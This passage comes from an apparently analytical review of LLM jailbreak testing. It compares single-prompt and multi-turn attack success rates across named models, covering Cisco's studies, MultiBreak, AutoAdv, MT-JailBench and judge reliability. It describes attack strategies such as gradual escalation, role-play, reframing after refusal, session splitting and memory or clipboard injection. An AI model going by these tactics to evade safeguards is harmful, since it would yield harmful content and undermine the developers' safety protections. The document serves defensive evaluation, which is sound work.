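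Li and colleagues distinguish this from an attack in which someone tries several routes to the same goal and uses what he learns on one route to choose his next step on another. In that kind of attack, each conversation may contain the whole goal, and most may fail. A monitor could detect the search itself, for instance by finding twenty conversations that share a beginning and then branch. Testers who score each conversation separately would record many failures and one success, without showing that the failures helped produce the success.

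Tools and stored memory give an attacker more ways to plant text that affects a model later. An AI agent's actions can also do harm while its replies stay polite. *MobileJailBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a simulated phone with 28 apps. Part of an attack can arrive through the clipboard instead of the user's message. A memory feature could connect a conversation on Monday with one on Friday. These attacks challenge the assumption that a conversation contains everything relevant to its safety. A single-prompt suite misses both the planted text and the action because it starts from a clean state and judges only the reply.

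Testers also have to decide what to clear between trials. If a memory from trial 12 remains in trial 13, the trials aren't independent, because the memory may affect whether trial 13 succeeds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks testers to report whether they reset the conversation state, the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed task.

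### Why single-turn attacks are the case T = 1

Feng and colleagues represent an attack as a sequence of prompts, q₁ to q_T. A single-turn attack is the special case T = 1, and any attack with T > 1 is multi-turn.

Let V_T be the highest chance of reaching a given harmful goal that any attacker could achieve in at most T turns. An attacker who may take five turns can also stop after one, so extra turns can't lower this chance:

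V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃ ≤ …

A developer who shows that V₅ is below 1% has also shown that V₁ is below 1%, but the reverse doesn't hold. A model that refused every first message and answered every second one would have V₁ = 0 and V₂ = 1. It would score perfectly on single prompts but offer no protection once a user sent a second message.

The number of possible attacks also grows quickly with T. With only 100 messages to choose from, an attacker has 100 possible single-turn attacks but 100⁵, or ten billion, five-turn attacks. Testers can try all the single-turn attacks but only a tiny fraction of the five-turn ones. Feng and colleagues see this growth as a central difficulty of multi-turn testing, and they reduce it by planning all the prompts in advance. Their attacker is therefore multi-turn but not adaptive, and a model that resists it might still fail against an attacker who adapts to the replies.

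Feng and colleagues say that work on multi-turn attacks "strictly" includes the earlier work on single turns. That is true of the set of possible attacks, but a suite of 500 conversations contains only 500 opening messages, which nobody chose for being the best single-turn attacks. Conley and Chang found three Amazon models that gave way to single prompts more often than to conversational attacks. This would be impossible if the tests measured V₁ and V_T, the model's vulnerability to the strongest possible single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It is unsurprising when the two suites contain different samples of attacks, and it means a developer has to run both.

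Single-prompt tests (T = 1) don't fully cover multi-turn attacks, even when a tester copies whole conversations into one prompt. *M2S* (2025) converted multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, and many tactics kept their effect. The paper suggests that others, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal, may depend on a real exchange, but its counts make that less certain. Of 18 uses of this tactic, 10 appear to have scored highly in both forms and only one dropped to zero. Converted conversations take little effort to add to a single-prompt suite, but someone has to hold each conversation before anyone can convert it, and another model might have replied differently at the second turn. A converted conversation also gives the product's filters only one message to check, while a real one would give them several.

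A single-prompt suite sets T, the limit on turns, to one. It usually also allows only one attempt per goal, one conversation and one account, and starts with no stored memory. Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on turns, retries, messages to the model and sampled strategies for this reason. A developer who raises the turn limit to ten but leaves the other limits at one has tested longer conversations, but not an attacker who starts again.

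### How published taxonomies compare

Few of the many ways researchers have sorted jailbreaks are based on what the attacker carries over. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups jailbreaks by the linguistic and strategic means they use to succeed, and contrasts this with taxonomies based on the type of risk or the part of the system attacked. EvalSafetyGap uses four overlapping axes: optimised strings, changes of meaning and wording, interaction over several turns, and the misuse of tools.

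Conley and Chang report results for five families of multi-turn strategy: role-play or persona adoption, contextual ambiguity or misdirection, refusal reframing or redirection, information decomposition and reassembly, and Crescendo or incremental escalation. Cao and colleagues use seven methods:

- **Scene construct** pretends that the request serves a protective or beneficial purpose.
- **Purpose reverse** exploits the model's difficulty with negation and reversed logic.
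- **Role play** assigns the model a character and relies on it to stay consistent.
- **Topic change** moves by degrees from harmless to harmful subjects.
- **Reference attack** hides the subject behind neutral descriptions and pronouns.
- **Fallacy attack** argues from false premises.
- **Probing question** raises increasingly sensitive topics to find the model's limits.

The next table shows roughly how the kinds of attack above correspond to these labels and to the four dimensions that Li and colleagues use.

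| Kind of attack | Conley and Chang | Cao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Separate single-turn test | None | Out of scope |
| Repeated or varied prompts | None | None | Trajectory branching, if some attempts guide others |
| Gradual escalation | Crescendo | Topic change, probing question, reference attack | Dialogue escalation |
| Early role or framing | Role-play | Role play, scene construct | Dialogue escalation |
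| Reframing after a refusal | Refusal reframing | None | Strategy refinement |
| Splitting within a conversation | Decomposition and reassembly | None | Dialogue escalation |
| Very long context | None | None | Out of scope if one prompt contains it all |
| Splitting across conversations | None | None | Session splitting |
| Tools or stored memory | None among the five | None | A separate attribute of any attack |

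The labels purpose reverse, fallacy attack and contextual ambiguity have no rows of their own in the table because they describe how an attacker words a message, which could be a single prompt or the tenth turn of a conversation. A threat model needs to cover wording as well as carry-over, but a long list of wordings can make a test look broader than it is. A test that uses seven methods, all within one conversation, covers none of the attacks in the table's bottom rows.

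Conley and Chang had a sixth family, labelled "artifact", but left it out of the comparison because it had too few attacks per model. They also acknowledge that their collection may under-represent long, tool-based and context-rich failures. These failures are the hardest to write down as prompts, so other collections probably have the same bias.

Even specialists are uncertain about the boundaries between labels. Two reviewers working on Li and colleagues' survey independently gave the same labels to 40 of the 45 methods, although each method could have more than one. They disagreed mainly about whether an attack changed its strategy while running or only during preparation, and whether several branches formed one coordinated search, both of which depend on what the attacker carries over.

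A label also doesn't show how someone ran the test. SafeDialBench contains 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese. Human annotators wrote the user's messages while talking to one of three language models, adapting to its replies. But when Cao and colleagues test a new model, they give it these finished dialogues as its history, so the attack no longer adapts. A model that would have refused at turn two still has to continue from a history in which another model replied. The test measures how a model behaves in a given situation, and is weaker evidence of whether an attacker could get that model into the situation.

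Attacks vary just as much in length. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conversations in its own collection have 2 to 6 turns and those in SafeDialBench have 3 to 10. Those in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a collection from human testers, have 2 to 34. A developer who reports testing "gradual escalation" may therefore mean a conversation of three messages or one of thirty.

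### Which attackers and harms to plan for

A long list of attacks may draw the complaint that researchers study whatever breaks a model, whether or not it matters. The speaker in *How (not) to hack AI?*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, grants that worst-case attackers with advanced optimisation methods deserve study. But the speaker thinks such work has come to take up a disproportionate part of the literature, without enough thought about whether the jailbreaks it finds are relevant to real safety issues. Success rates can also mislead, because newer models are designed to lecture and refuse less, and many benchmarks still count answers as failures when current safety policies allow them.

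*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) gives this complaint some experimental support. It measures how much each attack improves a model's safety when developers use it for red teaming, and finds that this improvement is only weakly related to the attack's success rate. Combining the attacks that are most useful individually also doesn't necessarily produce the most useful set. These results are a reason not to rank threats by success rate alone, although an attack's usefulness for defence isn't the same as its relevance to real harm.

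The critique is a good reason to shorten the list in places, but it doesn't justify leaving out multi-turn attacks. The same talk describes neglecting multi-turn attackers as one of the two main failures of jailbreak research, and calls such attackers very prevalent. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) also calls for more realistic threat models. It suggests that most earlier work on defences used only automated attacks because human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

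A threat model can shorten its list of attacks by specifying who the attacker is, what he wants and what resources he has. The threat specialists in Clymer and colleagues' example begin by narrowing a broad category such as cyber offence to a specific route to harm. The attacker's goal affects which attacks make sense. Someone who wants one abusive message has no reason to spread the request over three accounts, but someone with a plan that takes weeks may have a hundred questions, which he can split up with little extra effort.

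An attacker's limited resources rule out few kinds of attack. Even the novice in that example can open several accounts and send thousands of messages, so he can use every kind in the table unless the product prevents it. He can't read the internal signals of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Zhang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who sees only the text of the replies. A developer that publishes its model's weights would also have to list attacks on the internals.

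*MobileJailBench* shows how to draw such a boundary. Its attacker may give the agent instructions and place text in designated spots such as the clipboard. The attacker may not otherwise change the simulated phone, call privileged functions, or tamper with the system instructions, the model or the test software. Because these limits are explicit, a reader can dispute a specific one, for example by pointing out that a real attacker could send the phone a text message.

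Single-prompt results are a poor guide to which harms a threat model can leave out. Song and colleagues found that models were much more vulnerable in conversations to some categories of harm that had looked benign in single-turn tests.

### What a complete list can mean

A developer cannot list every possible attack, because there are too many possible messages to list. The developer can therefore claim only that a threat model is complete over stated dimensions. The developer lists the possible values of each dimension and, for each combination of values, either runs a test or gives a reason for not running one.

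A threat model can classify attacks by whether they use the attacker's notes, the conversation history and the product's stored state, which gives eight combinations. One fixed prompt uses none of the three. Repeated prompts use only the notes, a scripted conversation uses only the history, and an attacker who adapts within a conversation uses both. A developer can go through all eight combinations in an afternoon and see which ones its tests don't cover. It can then describe how far the tests go within each combination by giving the limits on turns, retries, accounts and text length.

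Tests that are complete in this sense can still miss weaknesses, because each combination contains an endless number of attacks and testers sample only a few. The dimensions may also be incomplete. For example, a developer might test English text thoroughly and never consider other languages, images or speech. Li and colleagues could place all 45 attack methods in their four dimensions, but they derived the dimensions from those methods, so the fit is no evidence that new attacks will fit too.

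A claim of robustness should therefore state its limits, for example "against attackers who see only text, use up to 50 turns and 20 restarts per goal, and hold at most three accounts, in a product without tools or memory". Reviewers can then check whether the tests match the claim and whether real attackers are likely to stay within those limits. The developer should also date its reasons for leaving something out. If it adds memory in the next release, it needs to reconsider the four combinations with stored state, which it had reasonably excluded.

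## Experiments that test the same models with single prompts and with conversations

The simplest way to find out whether single-prompt results carry over to conversations is to test the same models both ways. Conley and Chang did this in May 2026 with 15 closed models (available through an API but not for download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

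The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows eight of the models, ordered by their single-prompt results.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
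| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok the highest. GPT-5.4 looked nearly as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but nine models did better than GPT-5.4 in conversations, including its smaller versions GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). Single-prompt results were still somewhat informative, since the five Claude models did comparatively well on both tests, with ASRs below 4% on single prompts and between 11% and 17% in conversations.

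The three Amazon models are the exceptions, with lower ASRs in conversations than with single prompts. This is little reassurance, because an attacker can use whichever method works. A safety case should therefore start from the higher of the two rates. By that standard, Nova 2 Lite is far from the safest model in the group, because a third of the single prompts worked on it. Cisco instead gives the two results equal weight in the combined scores on its public leaderboard, which credits a model for resisting a method that an attacker can avoid.

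### Reasoning mode and attack strategy

In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning this mode on cut Grok 4.1 Fast's ASR by 44.83 points in conversations but by only about 10 points on single prompts, so a developer who tested only single prompts would have missed most of the benefit. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because the model, test software and prompt collections stayed the same.

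The result also limits the scope of a safety case, because evidence from tests with reasoning on doesn't cover customers who turn it off. Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model card that records such a large effect from a setting, and suggests that developers publish these effects. However, the result comes from one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general.

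Conley and Chang also compared the five families of multi-turn strategy described earlier. Across all the models, the average ASR ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang take this spread as a reason to report each strategy separately, but it gives little support for doing so, because the models are 80.41 points apart even when all strategies are pooled. A better reason would be that the models' ranking changes from one strategy to another.

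### How far to trust the comparison

The single prompts and the conversations came from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. One collection may contain requests that models comply with more readily. A difference in difficulty alone would raise or lower all the models' scores and leave their ranking roughly unchanged. The ranking did change, which suggests that the two collections expose different weaknesses, but these could relate to the subject of the requests as well as the number of turns.

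Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world. They also took the labels for success and failure from existing records without rechecking them. If the original judges were more lenient in one kind of test than the other, part of the gap would come from the judging.

The tests covered base models, without the filters and monitoring that a company may put around them. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce risk but don't eliminate it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). That is plausible, but the study didn't measure the reduction, so its results can't be used as failure rates for ChatGPT or any other product.

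The stated margins of error are probably too narrow. Each model's result for conversations rests on about 466 attacks but only about 97 conversations. Conley and Chang's formula treats the attacks as independent, which for GPT-5.4 gives a 95% margin of about ±3.9 points. Attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by

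√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 4.8, the average in this study, and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the margin grows to about ±6.7 points. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% easily survives this correction. The order of the seven models between 11% and 17% doesn't.

The ASR also counts attacks, while an attacker may need only one success per conversation. GPT-5.4's published ASR of 24.68% doesn't show how many conversations contained a successful attack. If the successes were spread randomly across attacks, about 74% of conversations would contain at least one, but if they were clustered as tightly as possible, only about 25% would. A developer should therefore report the success rate both per attack and per conversation.

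The evidence is much thinner for any single kind of harm. Among categories with at least 50 attacks, the ASR pooled over all the models ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Most combinations of model and category had only five attacks. If all five failed and were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would still be 45%. Conley and Chang therefore recommend using these categories to choose follow-up tests.

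Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and says the research informs its security product, Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest makes replication by a team without such a product more valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Cisco's proposed reporting rules

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models:

1. Publish the ASR for each of the five strategy families with every model release.
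2. Consider holding a release for review if the ASR rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most effective types of single prompt or the three most vulnerable types of content.
3. Review any model manually if its single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points.

The first rule would make it easier to see whether a good average hides a weakness, although all five families stay within one conversation.

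The second rule covers only weaknesses found with single prompts, such as those that produce hate speech or profanity, so a release could get much worse in conversations without triggering it. Its threshold is also too tight for small groups of prompts. Conley and Chang set it at 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model on the full set of 2,006 prompts was ±2.11 points. For 100 prompts with a 30% success rate, the margin is about ±9 points, so many alarms would be due to chance.

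Eight of the 15 models, namely GPT-5.2 and every model in the table except Claude Opus 4.5, exceed the threshold in the third rule. But exceeding it shows that the two tests disagree, not that the model is dangerous. A model with an ASR of 80% on both tests would pass, and one that improved only on single prompts could start to fail. The rule is useful as a warning that one test can't replace the other, provided the developer also sets limits on the ASRs themselves.

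Conley and Chang also suggest that buyers ask vendors for both single-prompt and multi-turn results, or commission independent multi-turn tests before approving a model. This would help a buyer who now sees only single-prompt scores, as long as the tests resemble the buyer's own use of the model.

### Cisco's study of open-weight models

Cisco had already tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, from eight developers in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). The average attack success rate was 13.11% on single prompts and 64.21% in conversations. The rate was higher in conversations for every model, from Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT, where it rose from 15.33% to 25.86%, to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where it rose from 12.70% to 86.18%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures for individual models range from about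 1.7 to 8.5 times.

The ranking changed less than in the study of closed models. The rank correlation between the single-prompt and conversation results is about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Mistral Large-2 came last on both tests. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which both had an ASR of 6.35% on single prompts, had ASRs of 54.20% and 39.66% in conversations. Single-prompt results therefore gave some guidance, but not enough to choose between two models with similar scores.

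Chang and colleagues find their results for GPT-OSS-20b roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time. This is true only of their single-prompt results. In conversations, attacks succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than OpenAI's refusal rates would suggest.

The open-weight study is also better evidence for reporting each strategy's results separately. Reframing after a refusal was the most successful of the five strategies against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma, and the least successful against Mistral Large-2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B. Role-play, the most successful family in the later study, was the least successful against four of the eight open-weight models. Within each model, the strategies differed by a modest 4 to 15 points, but a developer who tested only one strategy could have misjudged which models it worked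 on best.

Chang and colleagues suggest that developers' priorities explain much of the gap. They contrast Google's emphasis on safety with Mistral's statement that its model has no moderation mechanisms. But the study included only one model from each developer, so it can't separate the effect of priorities from the effects of size or training data. Gemma-3-1B-IT has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the Llama model has 70 billion. A very small model may give less harmful help in a long conversation because it loses track or writes poor answers. Gemma's ASR on single prompts was also above the group average, which makes unusually strong safety training a less likely explanation.

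Chang and colleagues used Cisco's own testing product, with one language model as attacker and another as judge. They acknowledge that the results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the tests might give different figures.

### MultiBreak and the problem of selected attacks

A fairer comparison would use the same harmful goals in both formats. Song and colleagues attempted this with MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 attack conversations covering 2,665 harmful goals. They used another attack program to write single prompts for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, the reported increase for six-turn conversations was up to 44.8%.

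But the comparison favored the conversations. Song and colleagues trained models to write attacks, tried them on several other models, and kept those that succeeded in at least three-quarters of the combinations of model and judge. The single prompts didn't have to pass this test. Focusing on the categories with the lowest single-prompt results also exaggerates the gap, because some of those results were probably low by chance.

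A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids much of this selection. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests from an existing collection and had their trained models turn them into conversations without further training.

| Model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
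| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations still succeeded more often, but by about 3 to 13 percentage points. For Llama, the longer conversations worked less often than the shorter ones. These results are quite uncertain, since 8% of 50 prompts is only four successes. The comparison also favours conversations in another way, because models trained to write attacks wrote the conversations, while the single prompts came unchanged from the earlier collection.

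The attacker in MultiBreak sends messages written in advance and doesn't adapt to the replies. Song and colleagues defend this choice by citing the cost of live interaction, and note that two collections built that way contain only 537 and 2,037 conversations.

The automated judges are a more serious problem. Human reviewers agreed with one judge, a GPT model, on 91.3% of the replies they checked from GPT-4.1-mini but only 13.4% of those from DeepSeek. On CoSafe, an older collection of conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an ASR of 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge can therefore affect the measured ASR more than the choice between single prompts and conversations. A paired test needs at least to use the same judge for both, and people need to check that judge separately for each model.

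MultiBreak also reports that one defence reduced the ASR of GPT-4.1-mini from 71.0% to 19.4%, so developers can't apply a base model's ASR to a protected product. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

### AutoAdv and the strength of the single prompt

The size of the gap also depends on how good the single prompt is. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) uses one language model to attack another, read its refusals and try again in the same conversation. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

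Four months later, in a revised version of *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) reported an ASR of 95% on the same model within six turns, "a 24% improvement over single-turn baselines". The single-turn rate was about 71% if they mean percentage points, or about 77% if they mean a relative improvement. Either way, the improved attacker succeeded with its first message roughly twice as often as in July, which narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. The set of harmful requests and the scoring had also changed, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

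The program stops when an attack succeeds or when it reaches the turn limit. Each turn is therefore also another attempt, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation itself helps. In the revised version, the attack success rate rose for all four target models, but the later turns added much less than the earlier ones.

The revised scoring may also inflate the results. An automated judge gives each reply from 1 to 5 points for how convincing it is (C) and how specific it is (L), and sets R to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The total is

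S = (C + L + 5(1 − R)) / 15

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. A reply that isn't a refusal passes with C = 1 and L = 2, which describes an unconvincing answer with little detail. A refusal can pass too, if C and L add up to at least 8. The judge may rarely score refusals that highly, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Reddy and colleagues had acknowledged in the first version that people didn't review the replies on a large scale.

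Two of AutoAdv's three authors gave high schools as their affiliation, and the team ran its first experiments from a personal computer, using commercial models over the internet. Automated multi-turn attacks are therefore well within the $30,000 budget of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, though perhaps not within every novice's skills.

### What a developer can conclude from a paired test

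Three experiments on Llama-3.1-8B produced very different pictures of the same model.

| Experiment | Single prompts | Conversations | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 50 new requests | 8% | 21% | Attacks came from trained models instead of an existing collection |
| Reddy and colleagues, July version | 35% | 86% | The attacker had up to five attempts instead of one |
| Reddy and colleagues, November version | 71% or 77% | 95% | The attacker had up to six attempts instead of one |

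A model's single-turn attack success rate (ASR) depends on the prompts, the requests and the judge, so a developer can't measure it once and use that figure for every comparison with multi-turn attacks. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn ASR depends on them too. A developer could make the gap look small by using excellent single prompts, or large by using poor ones.

An older experiment, reported in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), came closer to changing only the format. Researchers put the same attacks into both formats, and the average success rates were 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. Although the averages were similar, some attacks worked in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as single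 prompts and none only as conversations. The models are old, and fixed attacks leave out much of what an adaptive attacker could do. Still, the experiment shows that a small difference in ASR doesn't make one kind of test redundant.

In both Cisco studies, the models' rankings changed between single prompts and conversations, and the largest changes are too big to be sampling error. The cause remains unclear, because the conversations differed from the single prompts in content, number of attempts or attacker effort. A developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If extra attempts are responsible, a limit on retries might help, but a model that complies because of its own earlier replies may need different training.

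None of these experiments measured how much harm successful attacks would cause. In Conley and Chang's single-prompt tests, models were most vulnerable to prompts for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which have little bearing on a safety case about deaths per year. An attack success rate also doesn't measure E(r), the extra time needed to evade safeguards in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model.

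## Experiments on why conversations succeed: context, extra attempts and scoring

Attacks may succeed more often in conversations because the accumulated context weakens the model's refusals, or because a conversation gives the attacker more tries. In the romance-scam conversation, the fourth message might work because the model has already given three friendly replies, or because any message has some chance of working and this was the attacker's fourth try. The attacker also learns from each reply and can use what he learns in the same conversation or in a new one. To separate these explanations, a tester has to give the attacker the same number of tries with and without the conversation history.

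### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other tries. The chance of at least one success in N tries is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In Conley and Chang's Cisco study of closed models, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 2.74% on single prompts and 24.68% in conversations. Extra tries could produce a rise of about this size without any help from context if successes were counted per goal. If each try independently has a 2.74% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 13% after five tries and about 24% after ten. But Conley and Chang counted successes per attack. If each attack was a single try, repetition alone would have left the rate at 2.74%, and something else must explain the rise.

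Extra tries also add less when some goals are much harder than others. In the extreme case, where tries always succeed on 2.74% of goals and never on the rest, five hundred tries still achieve only 2.74% of the goals. A calculation from the average p therefore overestimates how many goals repeated tries achieve.

The overestimate can be large. In *SEMA-AUTO*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a language model they had trained to hold conversations. The attacking model achieved 38.4% of the 159 HarmBench goals with one attempt per goal and 74.2% with ten, where the formula predicts over 99%. The one-attempt and ten-attempt figures come from separate runs, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap between the predicted and measured rates.

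Different versions of an attack also tend to fail on the same goals. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) sent Llama-3-70B a collection of attacks, each in three formats, with success rates of 63.1%, 62.6% and 59.2%. At least one format worked for 70.6% of the attacks, compared with the 94% expected if the outcomes had been independent.

An attacker who adapts can do better than the formula predicts, because his later tries are better than his first. A more general version allows for this:

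P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Here p₂ is the chance that the second try succeeds after the first fails, p₃ is the chance that the third succeeds after two failures, and so on. This holds for any single goal, even if the tries are not independent. If context weakens refusals, the chance of success should rise during a conversation and drop when the attacker sends the same message in a new one. If only the number of tries matters, the message should work equally often in both conversations. Context could also help the defender, since a model that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again.

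### Giving attacks the same budget

Researchers usually publish a new conversational attack with its own judge and its own limits on turns and retries. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues reran five such attacks on the same 159 harmful goals and four target models. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed. These choices made a large difference to the results for GPT-5.

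| Attack | Original budget, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original conditions, but Crescendo did better once both had the same budget and judges. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last. Crescendo came first on the other three models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3) under the common conditions, with success rates of 67.3%, 63.5% and 45.9%.

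The smaller budget hurt some attacks far more than others. Averaged over the four models, ActorBreaker lost 29 percentage points, X-Teaming 23 and Chain of Attack 20, while Foot-In-The-Door lost 4 and Crescendo gained slightly. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming normally start again with a new approach when a conversation fails, and Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly within a conversation, so much of their published success came from extra searching. A smaller budget shouldn't help any attack, so Crescendo's gain of 5 points on GPT-4o probably reflects variation between runs.

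All five attacks are conversational, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten exchanges in a conversation achieve more than ten separate prompts. A developer who wants to test that should send the target the same number of messages in both conditions, including retries. The final transcript can omit some of these messages. As Feng and colleagues point out, Chain of Attack deletes turns as it goes, so its average of 2.7 turns leaves out many of the messages it sent.

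The budget should also include practice. Feng and colleagues' attacker, SEMA-Auto, reached only 7.5% of the HarmBench goals on GPT-5.4 after training against a small Llama model, but 53.5% after training against GPT-5.4 itself. Going by their settings, the main stage of that training took about 35,000 conversations with the target (28 for each of 416 goals, repeated three times). Describing the attack as "one attempt per goal" leaves out this training. A company that monitors accounts might notice 35,000 conversations about harmful goals, but it could not notice someone practising on a downloaded model. On GPT-oss-120B, which anyone can download, the same kind of training raised the success rate from 10.1% to 80.5%.

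Time is a more useful measure than the number of attempts for the uplift model in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The trained attacker took 30.9 minutes to work through all 159 goals on GPT-oss-120B. Training such an attacker took around two hours on eight data-centre GPUs. A safety case would have to add the time a novice would need to learn how to train an attacker, or to obtain one that someone else has trained.

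### Errors made by judges

Changing the judge affected some attacks even more than changing the budget. With the original budgets, requiring all three judges to agree cut Foot-In-The-Door's success rate by 66 percentage points on average and Chain of Attack's by 50, but Crescendo's by only 8. This rule can't raise the rate, because each extra judge can reject a success but not add one. How far the rate falls depends mostly on how lenient the attack's own judge was.

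A judge can also be biased towards the attack it came with. Two of the three judges give only a yes or no, one adapted from Chain of Attack and the other from Foot-In-The-Door. Zhang and colleagues found that these two usually gave similar success rates, but on the Foot-In-The-Door attack, the judge from Chain of Attack counted fewer than half as many successes as the attack's own judge. They suggest that researchers may tune a judge to their own attack and so inflate the results.

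Many attack programs also use a judge during the conversation and stop when it reports success. Any mistake in the attacker's favour then ends the conversation and is recorded as a success. Feng and colleagues tested this by having the same judges score the same replies again. Crescendo's judge confirmed its first verdict 82.8% of the time and X-Teaming's 92.0%, although both ran on settings meant to remove randomness. When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, the score usually fell a long way, from at least 80 out of 100 to 0 in 71.0% of cases.

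Stopping on a false success can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If a lenient judge wrongly scores a success at turn three and the conversation ends there, stricter judges will later mark the attack as a failure, though it might have succeeded at turn five. The attack could therefore succeed more often than the rate after rechecking suggests. For a safety case, the tester should give the attacker the strict judge from the start and let it continue until that judge scores a success or the budget runs out.

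Judges also disagree about single-turn attacks. FlipAttack, for example, reverses the characters of a request. Its success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 75.6% when scored by Qwen3 Guard, the most lenient of the three judges in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but 1.0% and 1.3% when scored by the other two. This is another reason for a paired test to use the same judge for both formats.

The choice of judge also matters for the newest models. SEMA-Auto's one-attempt success rate against GPT-6 Astra was 38.4% when scored by HarmBench's classifier, but 18.9% when scored by a judge based on GPT-4o mini. With ten attempts, the rates were 74.2% and 56.0%. Extra attempts raised the success rate under both judges, but the estimated risk from one attempt was about twice as high with HarmBench's classifier.

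Success rates for the same named attack can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues measured a 92.5% success rate for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o with the attack's own judge and original budget, and 44.7% under the common conditions. Feng and colleagues got 14.5% on the same model and the same 159 goals, using a different judge inside the attack because they couldn't reproduce the original. A developer who claims that a model resists Chain of Attack therefore has to specify which version was tested.

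### Scoring the final turn or any turn

Testers also have to decide which replies to score. Feng and colleagues score only the last reply in each conversation. They argue that if any harmful reply counted, a conversational attacker would get several chances where a single-prompt attacker gets one, and with no limit on turns it could continue until it succeeded by luck. They also want the attacker to recognize when it has succeeded. In their view, an attacker that gets a harmful answer but continues until the model refuses again found that answer by chance.

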